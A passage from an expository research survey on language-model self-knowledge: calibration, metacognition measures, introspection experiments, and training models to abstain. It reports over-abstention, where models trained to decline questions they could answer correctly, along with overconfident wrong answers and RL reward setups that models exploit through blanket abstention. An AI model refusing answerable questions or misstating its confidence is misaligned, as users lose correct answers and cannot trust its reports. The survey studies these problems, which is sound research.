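After training on trivia, the model gave low estimates to all the stories, whether or not it could complete them. A general sense of knowing should have carried over better. The researchers also trained the whole model along with the new output, so part of the ability may not have existed before the training.

A model can also give a high estimate without knowing anything. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking a model to name a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picks at random will be right about three quarters of the time.

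### Two calibrated signals

Cacioli describes an imaginary model that reports 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to trust. It lacks resolution, which measures how much the success rate varies between answers with different levels of confidence.

The Brier score combines calibration and resolution. If $p_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

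$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2 = \text{calibration error} - \text{resolution} + \bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the overall share of right answers. Lower scores are better. To get the calibration error, take the gap between each level of confidence and the success rate at that level, square it, and average over all answers. Resolution is the average squared gap between the success rate at each level and the overall rate $\bar{y}$.

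Suppose that a model's chance of being right varies from question to question and is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A binary signal is 0.25 when the chance is below a half and 0.75 when it is above. The chances average 0.25 in the lower half and 0.75 in the upper half, so the signal is perfectly calibrated. A graded signal that equals the exact chance for each question is also perfectly calibrated.

| Signal | Resolution | Brier score | AUROC |
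|---|---|---|---|
| Always reports 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Two values | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.75 |
| Four values | 0.0781 | 0.1719 | 0.81 |
| Fully graded | 0.0833 | 0.1667 | 0.83 |

All four signals have a calibration error of zero. They differ in resolution, but the binary signal has three quarters of the graded signal's. Their Brier scores differ by only 0.021, so a small calibration error can outweigh the graded signal's advantage. If every report from the graded signal were off by 15 percentage points, its Brier score would be 0.189, slightly worse than the binary signal's.

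Resolution alone can't show whether the model's sense of knowing is binary or graded either, because it also depends on which questions are asked. If the model always gets some questions right and the others wrong, even a binary signal can achieve the highest possible resolution.

The AUROCs that Kadavath and colleagues report can't show whether the signal is binary or graded either, because they only compare questions that a model gets right more than half the time with the rest. The 30 answers per question allow a better test within the first group. A graded signal should be higher for questions that the model gets right 29 times than for those it gets right 17 times, while a binary signal would be the same for both.

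### The confidence that models state

Most recent studies ask the model to give its confidence as a number, which works even when researchers can't access its internal activity. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions. Some of the answers were nearly impossible to know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

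Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, while a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing among the four options with a stated confidence of 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. (The binary signal in the example has the same score because a calibrated report of 25% or 75% always has an expected score of 0.25 × 0.75. The benchmark's figure has nothing to do with whether a signal is binary.)

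The models also used the scale differently. Claude Opus 4.6 spread its reports over the whole range, and its answers were right more often when its confidence was higher. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite placed nearly all of its reports either near 25% or between 80% and 100%, and had the worst Brier score, 0.367. It scored badly because it was far too confident in the 80% to 100% range, not because its reports look almost binary. As the example shows, reports that use only two values can be perfectly calibrated.

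When confidence reports cluster at a few values, this may also reflect how models write numbers more than the signal behind the reports. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) found that six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, used only 15 to 28 of the 101 values on a scale from 0 to 100. Three values made up at least 78% of each model's reports. Gemini gave 100 for 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, the models' reports still clustered near the top.

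In a word-naming experiment, Xia and colleagues compared models' stated confidence with the probability the models assigned internally to their own answer being correct. Even when the models were told to use the full range and avoid round numbers, their stated ratings took only 3 to 19 distinct values, while the internal probabilities took between 440 and 1,330. At least some of the coarseness therefore appears only when the model turns its confidence into a written number.

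Newer models still state high confidence in wrong answers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six labs on questions that required working with evidence. The models stated a confidence of 80 or more for 72% of their wrong answers and below 50 for 9%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of about 98 but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the clean condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. No model abstained, but the test gave no credit for abstaining.

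A result from mathematics fits a graded signal better than a binary one. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, then estimate its chance on each. For the 87 conjectures left after an audit, the estimates predicted success with an AUROC of 0.714. A signal that only sorted problems into "can solve" and "can't solve" would have put all of them in the same group, so it could not have ranked them. However, judging the difficulty of a conjecture is very different from recognising a footballer's name.

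### Metacognitive efficiency

A model's confidence usually separates right from wrong answers better on an easy task than on a hard one. This makes it hard to compare how well two models monitor themselves when one is better at the task. Psychologists address this with a measure called meta-$d'$.

Take a task with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a review is positive or negative. The usual $d'$ measures how well the model tells the two kinds of review apart. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, define meta-$d'$ as the $d'$ that an ideal observer would need to produce the model's confidence ratings. Metacognitive efficiency is the ratio

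$$M = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

An $M$ of 1 means that the model's confidence reflects all of the information behind its answers. If $d'$ is 2 and meta-$d'$ is 1.5, then $M$ is 0.75, and the confidence reflects only part of that information.

Servajean and Servajean tested GPT-5 and two other models from 2025 on three two-choice tasks, with at least 10,000 trials per task. Every value of $M$ was above 0.5 but clearly below 1. The models' confidence was informative, but it didn't reflect all the information they had used to choose their answers.

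You can't tell from $M$ how many values the signal takes. Mistral's model used essentially two of the five confidence levels on one task. Servajean and Servajean point out that this can happen even when confidence separates right from wrong answers as well as possible.

Meta-$d'$ also doesn't suit most questions about people and places. When a model answers "Where was Lewandowski born?", it isn't choosing between two categories, so ordinary $d'$ has no clear meaning. Dai and Wang report values of $M$ from 0.62 for Qwen3-30B to 0.92 for GPT-5.2, but they calculate both $d'$ and meta-$d'$ from how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Their $M$ therefore compares one confidence signal with itself at different cutoffs. Cacioli used a similar method in an earlier version of his paper but now argues that it doesn't measure efficiency.

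He replaced it with the share of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right that confidence removes:

$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\ \text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

Here $H$ is the uncertainty before seeing the confidence, and $I$ is how much the confidence reduces it. On trivia questions, the average log-probability of an answer's tokens removed 15% of the uncertainty for Gemma 2 and 30% for the base version of Llama 3, with the other two models in between.

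In the example with evenly spread chances, the binary signal removes 19% of the uncertainty and the graded signal 28%. Cacioli's results cover the same range, but we can't tell from them which kind of signal the models have without knowing how the chances vary across the real questions. An earlier version of the paper reported that less accurate models had more informative confidence. After Cacioli corrected the scoring of the answers, that pattern weakened on trivia and disappeared on a second set of questions.

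### Three tests of self-knowledge

The claim that a model knows what it knows combines three ideas that researchers can test separately:

- The signal predicts whether the model will answer correctly.
- It does so better than an outsider could by looking at the question.
- The model uses the signal in deciding what to do, or can report it.

Many signals predict whether a model will answer correctly, including P(IK) and the probability the model assigns to its own answer. But this is a weak test of self-knowledge, because people can make such predictions without any access to the model. Anyone can predict that a model will struggle to name the colour of a kiosk in Madrid, and someone who follows Polish football could predict that it will know more about Lewandowski than about a lower-league player.

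### What an outsider could predict

Popularity is the simplest clue available to an outsider. KEEN predicted a model's accuracy better than page views did, but a stricter test is whether familiarity still improves predictions after accounting for popularity. Brzezinka tested this by adding the familiarity score to a prediction based on page views and entity type. The score improved predictions of error for Bielik 11B (p = 0.013) and Qwen3 14B (p < 0.001). If familiarity added nothing, an improvement at least as large as Bielik's would occur by chance about 13 times in 1,000.

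The p-values are evidence that familiarity adds something to the prediction, but they don't measure how much. Qwen3 gave mostly correct answers for only 7 of the 240 real entities, so its result depends on very few successes. Familiarity might also improve the prediction only because it reflects the training text more closely than page views do. If so, an outsider with exact counts from that text could predict just as well. Elsewhere in the paper, Brzezinka calls the question still open.

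Other models' failures are a stronger predictor of whether a model will fail. Xia and colleagues predicted whether a model would fail to name a word from how often five other models had failed on it, and compared this with several signals from the model itself.

| Signal | AUROC for predicting failure |
|---|---|
| Average failure of the other five models | 0.86–0.93 |
| Model's probability that its own answer is right | 0.72–0.84 |
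| Variety among 20 sampled answers | 0.73–0.81 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.58–0.72 |
| Probability of "yes" when asked if it would recognise the word | 0.52–0.70 |
| Stated rating from 0 to 100 | 0.50–0.59 |

The other models' failures were a better predictor than any of the model's own signals. Most of what makes a word hard for one model evidently makes it hard for others too. The model's own signals may still add something, because the comparison did not test whether combining them with the other models' failures would improve the prediction. The experiment also left out proper names, where models may differ more because knowing a name depends on what was in each model's training data.

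*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reached a similar result with general-knowledge questions. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B to predict whether their own answers and each other's were correct. The two models predicted Qwen's correctness about equally well, and the same was true for Llama's. If each model had a private sense of knowing, it should have predicted its own correctness better than the other model did.

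Kadavath and colleagues had already found a small advantage of this kind. They compared two models, A and B, that had the same size and design but different training data. On average, A estimated a 46% chance that it knew the answer to questions that only A answered correctly, and a 41% chance for questions that only B answered correctly. B's average estimates were 48% for questions that only B answered correctly and 41% for those that only A did.

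They also trained each model on the other's record of successes and failures. In predicting B's successes, B reached an AUROC of 0.872 and A reached 0.846. The two models predicted A's successes equally well.

### A guess based on a familiar name

Lindsey and colleagues raise a similar doubt about Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which features for known names suppress a default tendency to decline to answer. They say it is unclear whether this circuit reflects a deeper awareness of what the model knows or only a plausible guess based on the name. Haiku's false answer about Andrej Karpathy looks like such a guess. His name was familiar, which would usually mean that the model could name one of his papers, but it couldn't.

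Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) give the best reply in *Masked by Consensus*. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own hidden states or those of another model reading the same question. Across all the questions, the model's own hidden states were not consistently better predictors. But on factual questions, the models were both right or both wrong in about 80% of cases. If Gemma and Llama have both learned nothing about a lower-league player, any sign of ignorance in Gemma's hidden states will also predict Llama's failure. This makes it hard to detect any information about Llama's knowledge that only Llama's hidden states contain.

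Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, each model's own hidden states now predicted its success better than another model's did. They had no such advantage on maths problems, perhaps because difficulty there depends on the problem itself rather than on what a particular model has stored. The advantage on facts was close to zero in the early layers and grew in later ones, as expected if it comes from retrieving stored facts.

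The advantage was small. In a version of the experiment that added a larger model, it averaged 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC across layers on two of the three sets of factual questions. Even at the best layer, a model's own probe appears to have reached an AUROC of only about 0.5 to 0.6 on these questions, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. These questions probably include many facts that the models only half know, which would make success hard to predict from any source.

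Ashuach and colleagues have good evidence that a model's hidden states contain some information about its own success that other models lack. But this information could still be familiarity, because models differ in which names appeared in their training data and how often. When the researchers reduced the factual questions to their names and nouns, probes kept much of their ability to predict the model's success.

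Asking several questions about the same person would help separate familiarity with the name from knowledge of particular facts, since familiarity can't predict which answers will be right. If a model's own hidden states still predicted correctness better than another model's did, they would contain private information about those facts.

### Using and reporting the signal

Steering experiments leave it unclear whether a model's natural signal affects its decision to answer.

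Servajean and Servajean changed the stakes to test whether models use uncertainty spontaneously. When told that one of the two possible answers would be especially risky, all three models shifted their cutoff in the direction that the risk called for. This shows that they used uncertainty only if they changed the answers they were least sure of. If they gave the safer answer more often at random, $d'$ would fall, so a stable $d'$ would be better evidence that uncertainty guided the change.

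A model's stated confidence can be much less informative than its internal signals. In the experiment by Xia and colleagues, confidence ratings predicted failure at close to chance, while several other signals from the same models predicted it fairly well. One reason may be that the researchers asked how confident a model was that it could pick a word out of four options, but tested whether the rating predicted its ability to produce the word without options. Models could recognise most of the words they failed to produce, so a high rating before a failure was often justified.

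However, the ratings predicted which of the missed words a model would recognise only about as well as chance, with AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.56. The models could also reply that a word was on the tip of their tongue. Gemma 3 27B gave this reply for 4 of the 1,503 English words and Mistral 7B for 1,468. The two models differed much less in how many words they recognised but couldn't produce, at 364 and 521. How often a model gave this reply seems to depend more on its training than on what it could recall.

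Studies of introspection test more generally whether models can report their own internal states. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews two from 2025 with conflicting results. Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, and found that a model's judgements matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched another model's.

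A correct report can also come from clues in the prompt. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a test in which models report their own temperature, the setting that controls how random their word choice is. Whatever the real setting was, a model generally reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a "factual" sentence, a guess anyone could have made from reading the prompt.

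In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found this problem in an earlier experiment on stored facts. The original researchers gave models a false statement, such as one implying that the capital of France is Rome. They measured how strongly the model's internal activity favoured the stored answer, sorted the results into three levels, and asked the model to predict the level after seeing 30 labelled examples. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time, above the 33% expected from guessing.

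Singh and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the same labels. It saw only the initial representations of the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", before the model processed them in context. The classifier was right 50% of the time, so predicting the labels doesn't require access to the model's later activity. It may have had more training examples, but even so, Llama's success is not evidence of introspection.

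Another kind of experiment avoids this problem by adding a concept directly to the hidden states, then asking the model whether it notices anything. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can sometimes describe such states accurately, but not consistently. The paper counts an accurate report as introspective only if the report depends on the internal state and the model represents that state internally instead of merely putting it into words.

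Singh and colleagues added a condition in which the prompt suggested a concept but nobody changed the hidden states. Four open models often reported that someone had interfered with their activity, even after the researchers explained the difference. The models may therefore detect that something is unusual without detecting its source.

If a model says that it doesn't recognise "Roman Lewandowicz", the name's unfamiliarity could be triggering those words directly, without any internal representation of what the model knows. Singh and colleagues make a similar point with a program that prints a message whenever internal activity passes a threshold. The message could be accurate, but the program would not be monitoring itself in any strong sense. Whether a model monitors itself matters for the claim of self-knowledge, though a user who only wants the model to abstain at the right time may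 not care.

### What each view allows one to claim

A binary signal would indicate whether a model knows an entity, but not how well. That would be enough to support Ferrando and colleagues' suggestion that models represent some of their own capabilities, since recalling facts about an entity is a capability.

A graded signal could justify the stronger claim that a model knows how much it knows, if the signal rises with how much the model can recall about each entity and not just with the entity's popularity. Brzezinka's control for popularity gives this some support, though the claim would still apply only to entities, not to individual answers.

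On the two-stage view, a model can also have information about what it knows without using it, as Bielik 11B seems to. Another model might have an equally graded signal but only either answer or abstain. Neither its abstentions nor a stated confidence of 95% would show how finely graded the signal is.

To show that a model knows how much it knows and can report it, an experimenter could make small changes to the model's familiarity signal, within the range that real names produce. If the question stayed the same and the model's stated confidence rose and fell gradually with the signal, the report could not come from clues in the prompt. The experimenter would also need to show that the unaltered signal predicts the model's success better than other models can.

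## What each view means for training models to abstain

Bielik 11B separates famous from invented names almost perfectly but never abstains, so training has to connect the signal that a name is known to the decision to answer. If that signal is graded, developers also have to decide how much knowledge is enough to answer, which they usually do when they label the training examples.

### Sorting questions into known and unknown

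Developers usually start with a large set of questions that have agreed answers. They ask the model each question, label it known or unknown based on how well the model answered, and then train the model to answer the known questions and abstain on the rest.

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) tried an early version in *R-Tuning*. They took one answer per question from each of three LLaMA-type models, then put the questions that model answered correctly in a "certain" set and the rest in an "uncertain" set. They trained each model to give the correct answer to every question and to add "I am sure" or "I am unsure", depending on the set. With only one answer per question, a question the model gets right half the time is equally likely to get either label.

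A variant sampled ten answers per question and marked the half of the questions with the most varied answers as uncertain. This removes some of the luck, but it fixes the size of the two groups in advance, so a model that could answer nearly every question correctly would still be trained to be unsure about half of them.

The models trained to abstain declined at least 87% of questions that made no sense or contained made-up concepts, compared with at most 35% after ordinary fine-tuning. These are easy cases, like questions about invented athletes. For questions with real answers, Zhang and colleagues list the binary choice between "sure" and "unsure" as a limitation of their method.

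A model trained on binary labels can still produce a graded output, because the probability it gives to "sure" can take any value between 0 and 1. The researchers combined this probability with the probability of the answer to rank the model's answers. On unfamiliar subject areas in one test, the 13-billion-parameter model's ranking placed right answers above wrong ones more reliably than ordinary fine-tuning did (an average precision of 77 against 64). The 7-billion-parameter model's ranking was slightly less reliable than ordinary fine-tuning (75 against 78).

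Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, used a stricter label. They asked Llama 2 7B each trivia question ten times and counted the question as known only if all ten answers were right. A question the model got right nine times therefore got the same label as one it never got right. They then trained the model to respond to every question labeled unknown with a fixed sentence saying that the question was beyond its knowledge.

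### What a strict label costs

By this standard, 45% of the test questions counted as known for Llama 2 7B. The table shows the results after training for three sizes of Llama 2, with labels made separately for each size. All figures are shares of the full set of test questions.

| Model | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstains on "unknown" | Abstains on "known" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 28.6% | 6.0% | 46.2% | 19.2% |
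| 13B | 33.9% | 7.2% | 41.4% | 17.5% |
| 70B | 57.8% | 8.7% | 22.7% | 10.8% |

The smallest model gave few wrong answers and was right 83% of the time when it answered. But it abstained on 43% of the questions it had earlier got right ten times out of ten, so its over-abstention extended well beyond questions it only half knew.

The label probably explains some of this. A question that the model answers correctly 93% of the time has a 48% chance of passing the test of ten right answers. Training would then teach the model to answer about half of such questions and decline the rest, although it knows them all equally well. Neither a binary nor a graded signal could reproduce those labels, because chance decides which of these questions pass.

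Cheng and colleagues recovered some of the withheld answers with preference training, which shows the model a better and a worse reply to the same question. The 7B model's correct answers rose from 28.6% to 39.3% of the questions, while its abstentions on "unknown" questions fell from 46.2% to 38.6%. The two-stage view would predict this result if preference training mainly moved the cutoff.

They also report that stricter labels make the model more truthful, meaning it more often either answers correctly or abstains on an "unknown" question. Part of that gain may come from the scoring. Abstaining on a question the model gets right nine times out of ten counts as truthful under the strictest label, but as a mistake under a more lenient one.

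### Guesses learned from unfamiliar examples

Training on a few thousand questions changes what a model does on millions of others. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation. When a training question concerns something the model knows, the model can learn to produce the right answer. When it doesn't, the easiest way to reduce the training loss is to learn what sort of reply unfamiliar questions usually get. The result is a single blind guess,

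$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unfamiliar}} L(P, s_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the reply or reward that the developers supply for question $i$ and $L$ is the loss. The guess is the same for every unfamiliar question, and the model falls back on it when it meets new ones.

They tested this on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions. In one version, the correct option for unfamiliar training questions was always B or C. As new questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C.

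In an experiment with trivia questions, a question's unfamiliarity was the number of wrong answers in 12 attempts. A model trained only on correct answers gave more wrong answers as unfamiliarity rose, while one trained to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions abstained more. A third model was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but they were assigned regardless of familiarity, and its abstention rate did not vary with familiarity. Training examples of abstention therefore have to use questions that the particular model can't answer, and having many examples isn't enough.

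Cheng and colleagues found the same when they trained Llama 2 7B on labels made for a different model, Mistral 7B. Right answers dropped from 28.6% to 18.4%, and needless abstentions rose from 19.2% to 27.7%. The Mistral labels also marked more questions as unknown, which accounts for some of the difference.

In the trivia experiment, the labels were binary but abstention increased gradually. This fits a graded signal, although the rates are averages and could again come from a binary signal.

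### Four grades of knowledge

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) replaced the two labels with four. Their method, SliCK, asks the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, it collects the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, giving 170 answers per question.

- A fact is highly known if the most probable answer is right with all ten sets.
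- It is maybe known if that answer is right with some sets but not others.
- It is weakly known if that answer is never right but at least one random sample is.
- It is unknown if all 170 answers are wrong.

For PaLM 2-S, a Google model, the shares were 24%, 23%, 17% and 36%. The middle two groups, 40% of the facts, were neither fully known nor fully unknown. With binary labels, each of these facts has to be labeled either known or unknown.

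The researchers then trained the model on questions from one grade at a time, always with the correct answers, and tested it on new questions from all four grades. The table gives the accuracy when they stopped training at the best point.

| Trained only on | Highly known | Maybe known | Weakly known | Unknown | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 98.7% | 60.1% | 9.0% | 0.6% | 40.5% |
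| Maybe known | 98.4% | 69.9% | 12.1% | 1.0% | 43.6% |
| Weakly known | 95.0% | 59.2% | 8.6% | 0.4% | 39.2% |
| Unknown | 95.6% | 52.9% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 37.5% |

Training on maybe-known facts, the middle grade, worked best overall. Compared with training on highly known facts, it raised accuracy on other maybe-known facts by almost ten points, with almost no loss of accuracy elsewhere. Discarding maybe-known examples to get clean labels therefore removes the ones that best teach a model to use such facts.

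The table also shows the tradeoff in labelling the middle grade. A model that abstained on every maybe-known question would withhold answers that are right 60% to 70% of the time. If it answered them all, 30% to 40% of its answers would be wrong.

Training on unknown facts did little harm at first, because the model learned them slowly. With longer training it did a great deal. Accuracy on highly known facts fell from 95.6% to 55.8% for the model trained only on unknown ones. Across all the mixtures of training data, a simple formula described test accuracy well:

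$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the fractions of the whole training set that are known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. Learning an unknown example lowers accuracy about as much as learning a known one raises it. R-Tuning's main version risks this loss of accuracy because it trains the model on the correct answer even when it labels the question uncertain, though it made only one pass over the data.

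Gekhman and colleagues also took a training set of half known and half unknown facts and replaced the answers to the unknown ones with "I don't know". The rates below are calculated from the accuracy they report on answered questions and the share of questions the model answered.

| Labels for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |

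Wrong answers fell by 35 points and right ones by about 7. A fact was labeled known if even one of 170 answers was right, which is as lenient as the label could be, but the model still abstained too often. Almost all the lost right answers must have come from the three known grades, because the model hardly ever gets unknown facts right. We can't tell from these totals how the loss was divided among those grades.

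### Half-known facts are easier to lose

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) report the most recent results by grade in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 highly known facts, with or without 8,000 unknown ones, and then tested it on facts outside the training set. The table gives approximate accuracies at the end of training.

| Grade of the tested fact | Known facts only | Known and unknown facts | Both, with self-distillation |
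|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 95% | 80% | 92% |
| Maybe known | 60% | 43% | 58% |
| Weakly known | 4–5% | 14% | 13% |

Learning new facts reduced accuracy most on maybe-known facts, the middle grade, where it fell by about 21 points from its level before training, compared with 13 for highly known facts. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, accuracy fell by 18 to 19 points on maybe-known facts and 11 to 12 on highly known ones. Self-distillation, which penalises the model when its output probabilities move away from those of an earlier copy of itself, prevented most of the loss.

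Kaplan and colleagues attribute the damage to interference between similar names. Teaching the model that "Bergadena", a made-up city, is in Greece can make it place Milan there too. With a million such facts, accuracy on known facts fell by 39 points. When the invented places had random codes for names, it fell by at most 4. In their model of the process, the chance of losing a fact depends on

$$\frac{m}{\eta\sqrt{S/d}}$$

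and falls as this ratio rises. Here $m$ is the lead of the right answer over its closest rival, $\eta$ the learning rate, $S$ the accumulated overlap between the new names and the old one, and $d$ the number of dimensions. A half-known fact presumably has a small lead, so a small disturbance is enough to let a rival overtake it. The model predicts only the order in which facts are lost, but it explains the vulnerability of the middle grade by degrees of strength, with no need for a separate category.

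The result for random codes is hard to explain if training on unknown facts simply teaches a model to guess, since the model had to learn just as many unknown facts with random codes. The result doesn't contradict Kang and colleagues, because it concerns facts the model used to know, while they studied questions the model could never answer.

Surprisingly, training on highly known facts alone cut the model's accuracy on weakly known facts from about 16% to 4% or 5%. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that training on easy facts suppresses the more effortful retrieval that weakly known facts need.

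Both effects make over-abstention harder to measure. Developers label questions before training, but training can change which ones the model can answer. If a model loses a maybe-known fact during training, abstaining on it is correct, even though it counts as a mistake under the old label. Abstention labels would be more reliable if developers made them after any fine-tuning that teaches new facts.

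### A confidence target

Scoring rules, like labels, can set a cutoff. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests reward guessing because they give no credit for abstaining. On these tests, even an answer with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

They propose telling the model a confidence target $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$. If the chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is

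$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a target of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. An answer with a 60% chance of being right then scores $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ on average, so the model should abstain. With a target of 0.5, the same answer scores 0.2 and is worth giving.

To follow a changing target $t$, a model needs more than a binary signal that marks each question "known" or "unknown". Suppose it has only that signal, and its answers are right with average probability $a$ when the signal is "unknown" and $b$ when it is "known". Its best policy then changes only at $t = a$ and $t = b$. It should answer every question when $t$ is below $a$, only the "known" ones when $t$ is between $a$ and $b$, and none when $t$ is above $b$.

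In the earlier example, the chance of being right was spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the binary signal was either 0.25 or 0.75. The table compares the best use of that signal with the best use of a fully graded one.

| Target $t$ | Penalty | Abstention, two values | Abstention, graded | Score, two values | Score, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0% | 10% | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 50% | 30% | 0.32 | 0.35 |
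| 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 50% | 70% | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 100% | 90% | 0 | 0.05 |

At a target of 0.5, the binary signal works as well as the graded one because it happens to divide the questions in the right place. At 0.3, it makes the model abstain on questions it has a 40% chance of getting right, which it should answer. At 0.7, it makes the model answer questions it has a 60% chance of getting right, which it should decline. A binary signal can therefore make a model abstain too often or too rarely on half-known questions, depending on how heavily mistakes are penalized.

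In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions, with targets of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The models abstained more as the target rose, but not enough. At targets of 0.75 and 0.9, all four had negative scores and would have done better by never answering. Scores at the three targets above 0 improved when the model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. At a target of 0, scores improved when it chose the better of its two answers.

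Four targets are too few to tell whether the signal is binary or graded. With a binary signal, the abstention rate could change at most twice as the target rises, so an increase at all three steps would count against a binary signal. But at a target of 0 the instructions told the models never to abstain, so the first increase may only reflect being allowed to abstain.

Cheng and colleagues ran a better test by training a single model on labels with ten degrees of strictness. Each training question began with a number giving the strictness of its label. At test time, changing this number made the model answer more cautiously or more boldly. Its results were close to those of models trained separately for each level, and slightly more truthful overall. A single two-valued signal would have allowed only three patterns of behaviour, so the model evidently had finer information about the questions.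 However, this information could have come from the topic or wording as well as from familiarity with a name.

### Reinforcement learning with a reward for abstaining

Reinforcement learning can apply a scoring rule directly. A common method samples several replies to a question and makes the model more likely to produce the replies that score above the group's average.

If only right answers earn a reward, abstaining never scores higher than a wrong answer. *TruthRL* (2025) reports that such a reward quickly reduced abstention to almost zero. In the same paper, a three-way reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer preserved a meaningful level of abstention. This three-way reward is the confidence-target rule with $t = 0.5$.

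A fixed three-way reward can also make a model abstain too often. According to *KARL* (2026), most of the groups that affect abstention early in training contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining earns the highest reward in the group. For example, if a model has a 5% chance of getting a question right and gives eight answers, there is a 66% chance that all eight are wrong. Once the model abstains in every sample, all the replies in a group earn the same reward, so training has no difference in reward to learn from. *KARL* calls this an abstention trap. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives the same kind of collapse mathematically. The trap is a particular risk for half-known material, because the model might have learned to recall it reliably if it had kept answering.

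Several methods therefore use graded rewards. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains search agents with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and $1 - p$ for abstaining, where $p$ is the model's estimated chance of answering that question correctly before this training. The reward for abstaining is adjusted if the model abstains too often or too rarely. Without that adjustment, answering earns $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ more than abstaining on average. With a fixed reward of 0.5 for abstaining, the difference would be $p - 0.5$, which is half as large. Both rules still favour answering when $p$ is above 50% and abstaining when it is below.

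A cutoff that users can move requires a different method. *TIAR* (2026) describes one by Wu and colleagues in which the user states a risk level $t$ and the reward for abstaining is $2t - 1$. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, an answer with probability $p$ of being right has an average reward of $2p - 1$, so answering is better than abstaining only when $p$ exceeds $t$. This is the confidence target on a different scale.

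The size of the reward matters too. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), abstaining earned as much as a right answer, so a model could have earned the full reward by never answering. Qwen3-8B instead abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test about entities of varying popularity, and 27.5% of those in GPQA, a science test. According to the paper, this is because the easiest way to raise the reward without changing the model much is to keep confident answers and replace uncertain ones with abstentions. But an abstention rate doesn't show how many right answers were lost. A rate of 55% would be excellent for a model that could answer only 45% of the questions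 correctly, but a model that could answer 80% would be withholding many right answers.

Cheng and colleagues describe in more detail an earlier attempt to train Llama 2 7B to abstain. After reinforcement learning, the model answered 35.9% of the questions correctly and abstained on another 40.6% that it didn't know by their strict standard. The remaining 23.5% were wrong answers or needless abstentions. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same task produced fewer correct answers (28.6%) and more justified abstentions (46.2%).

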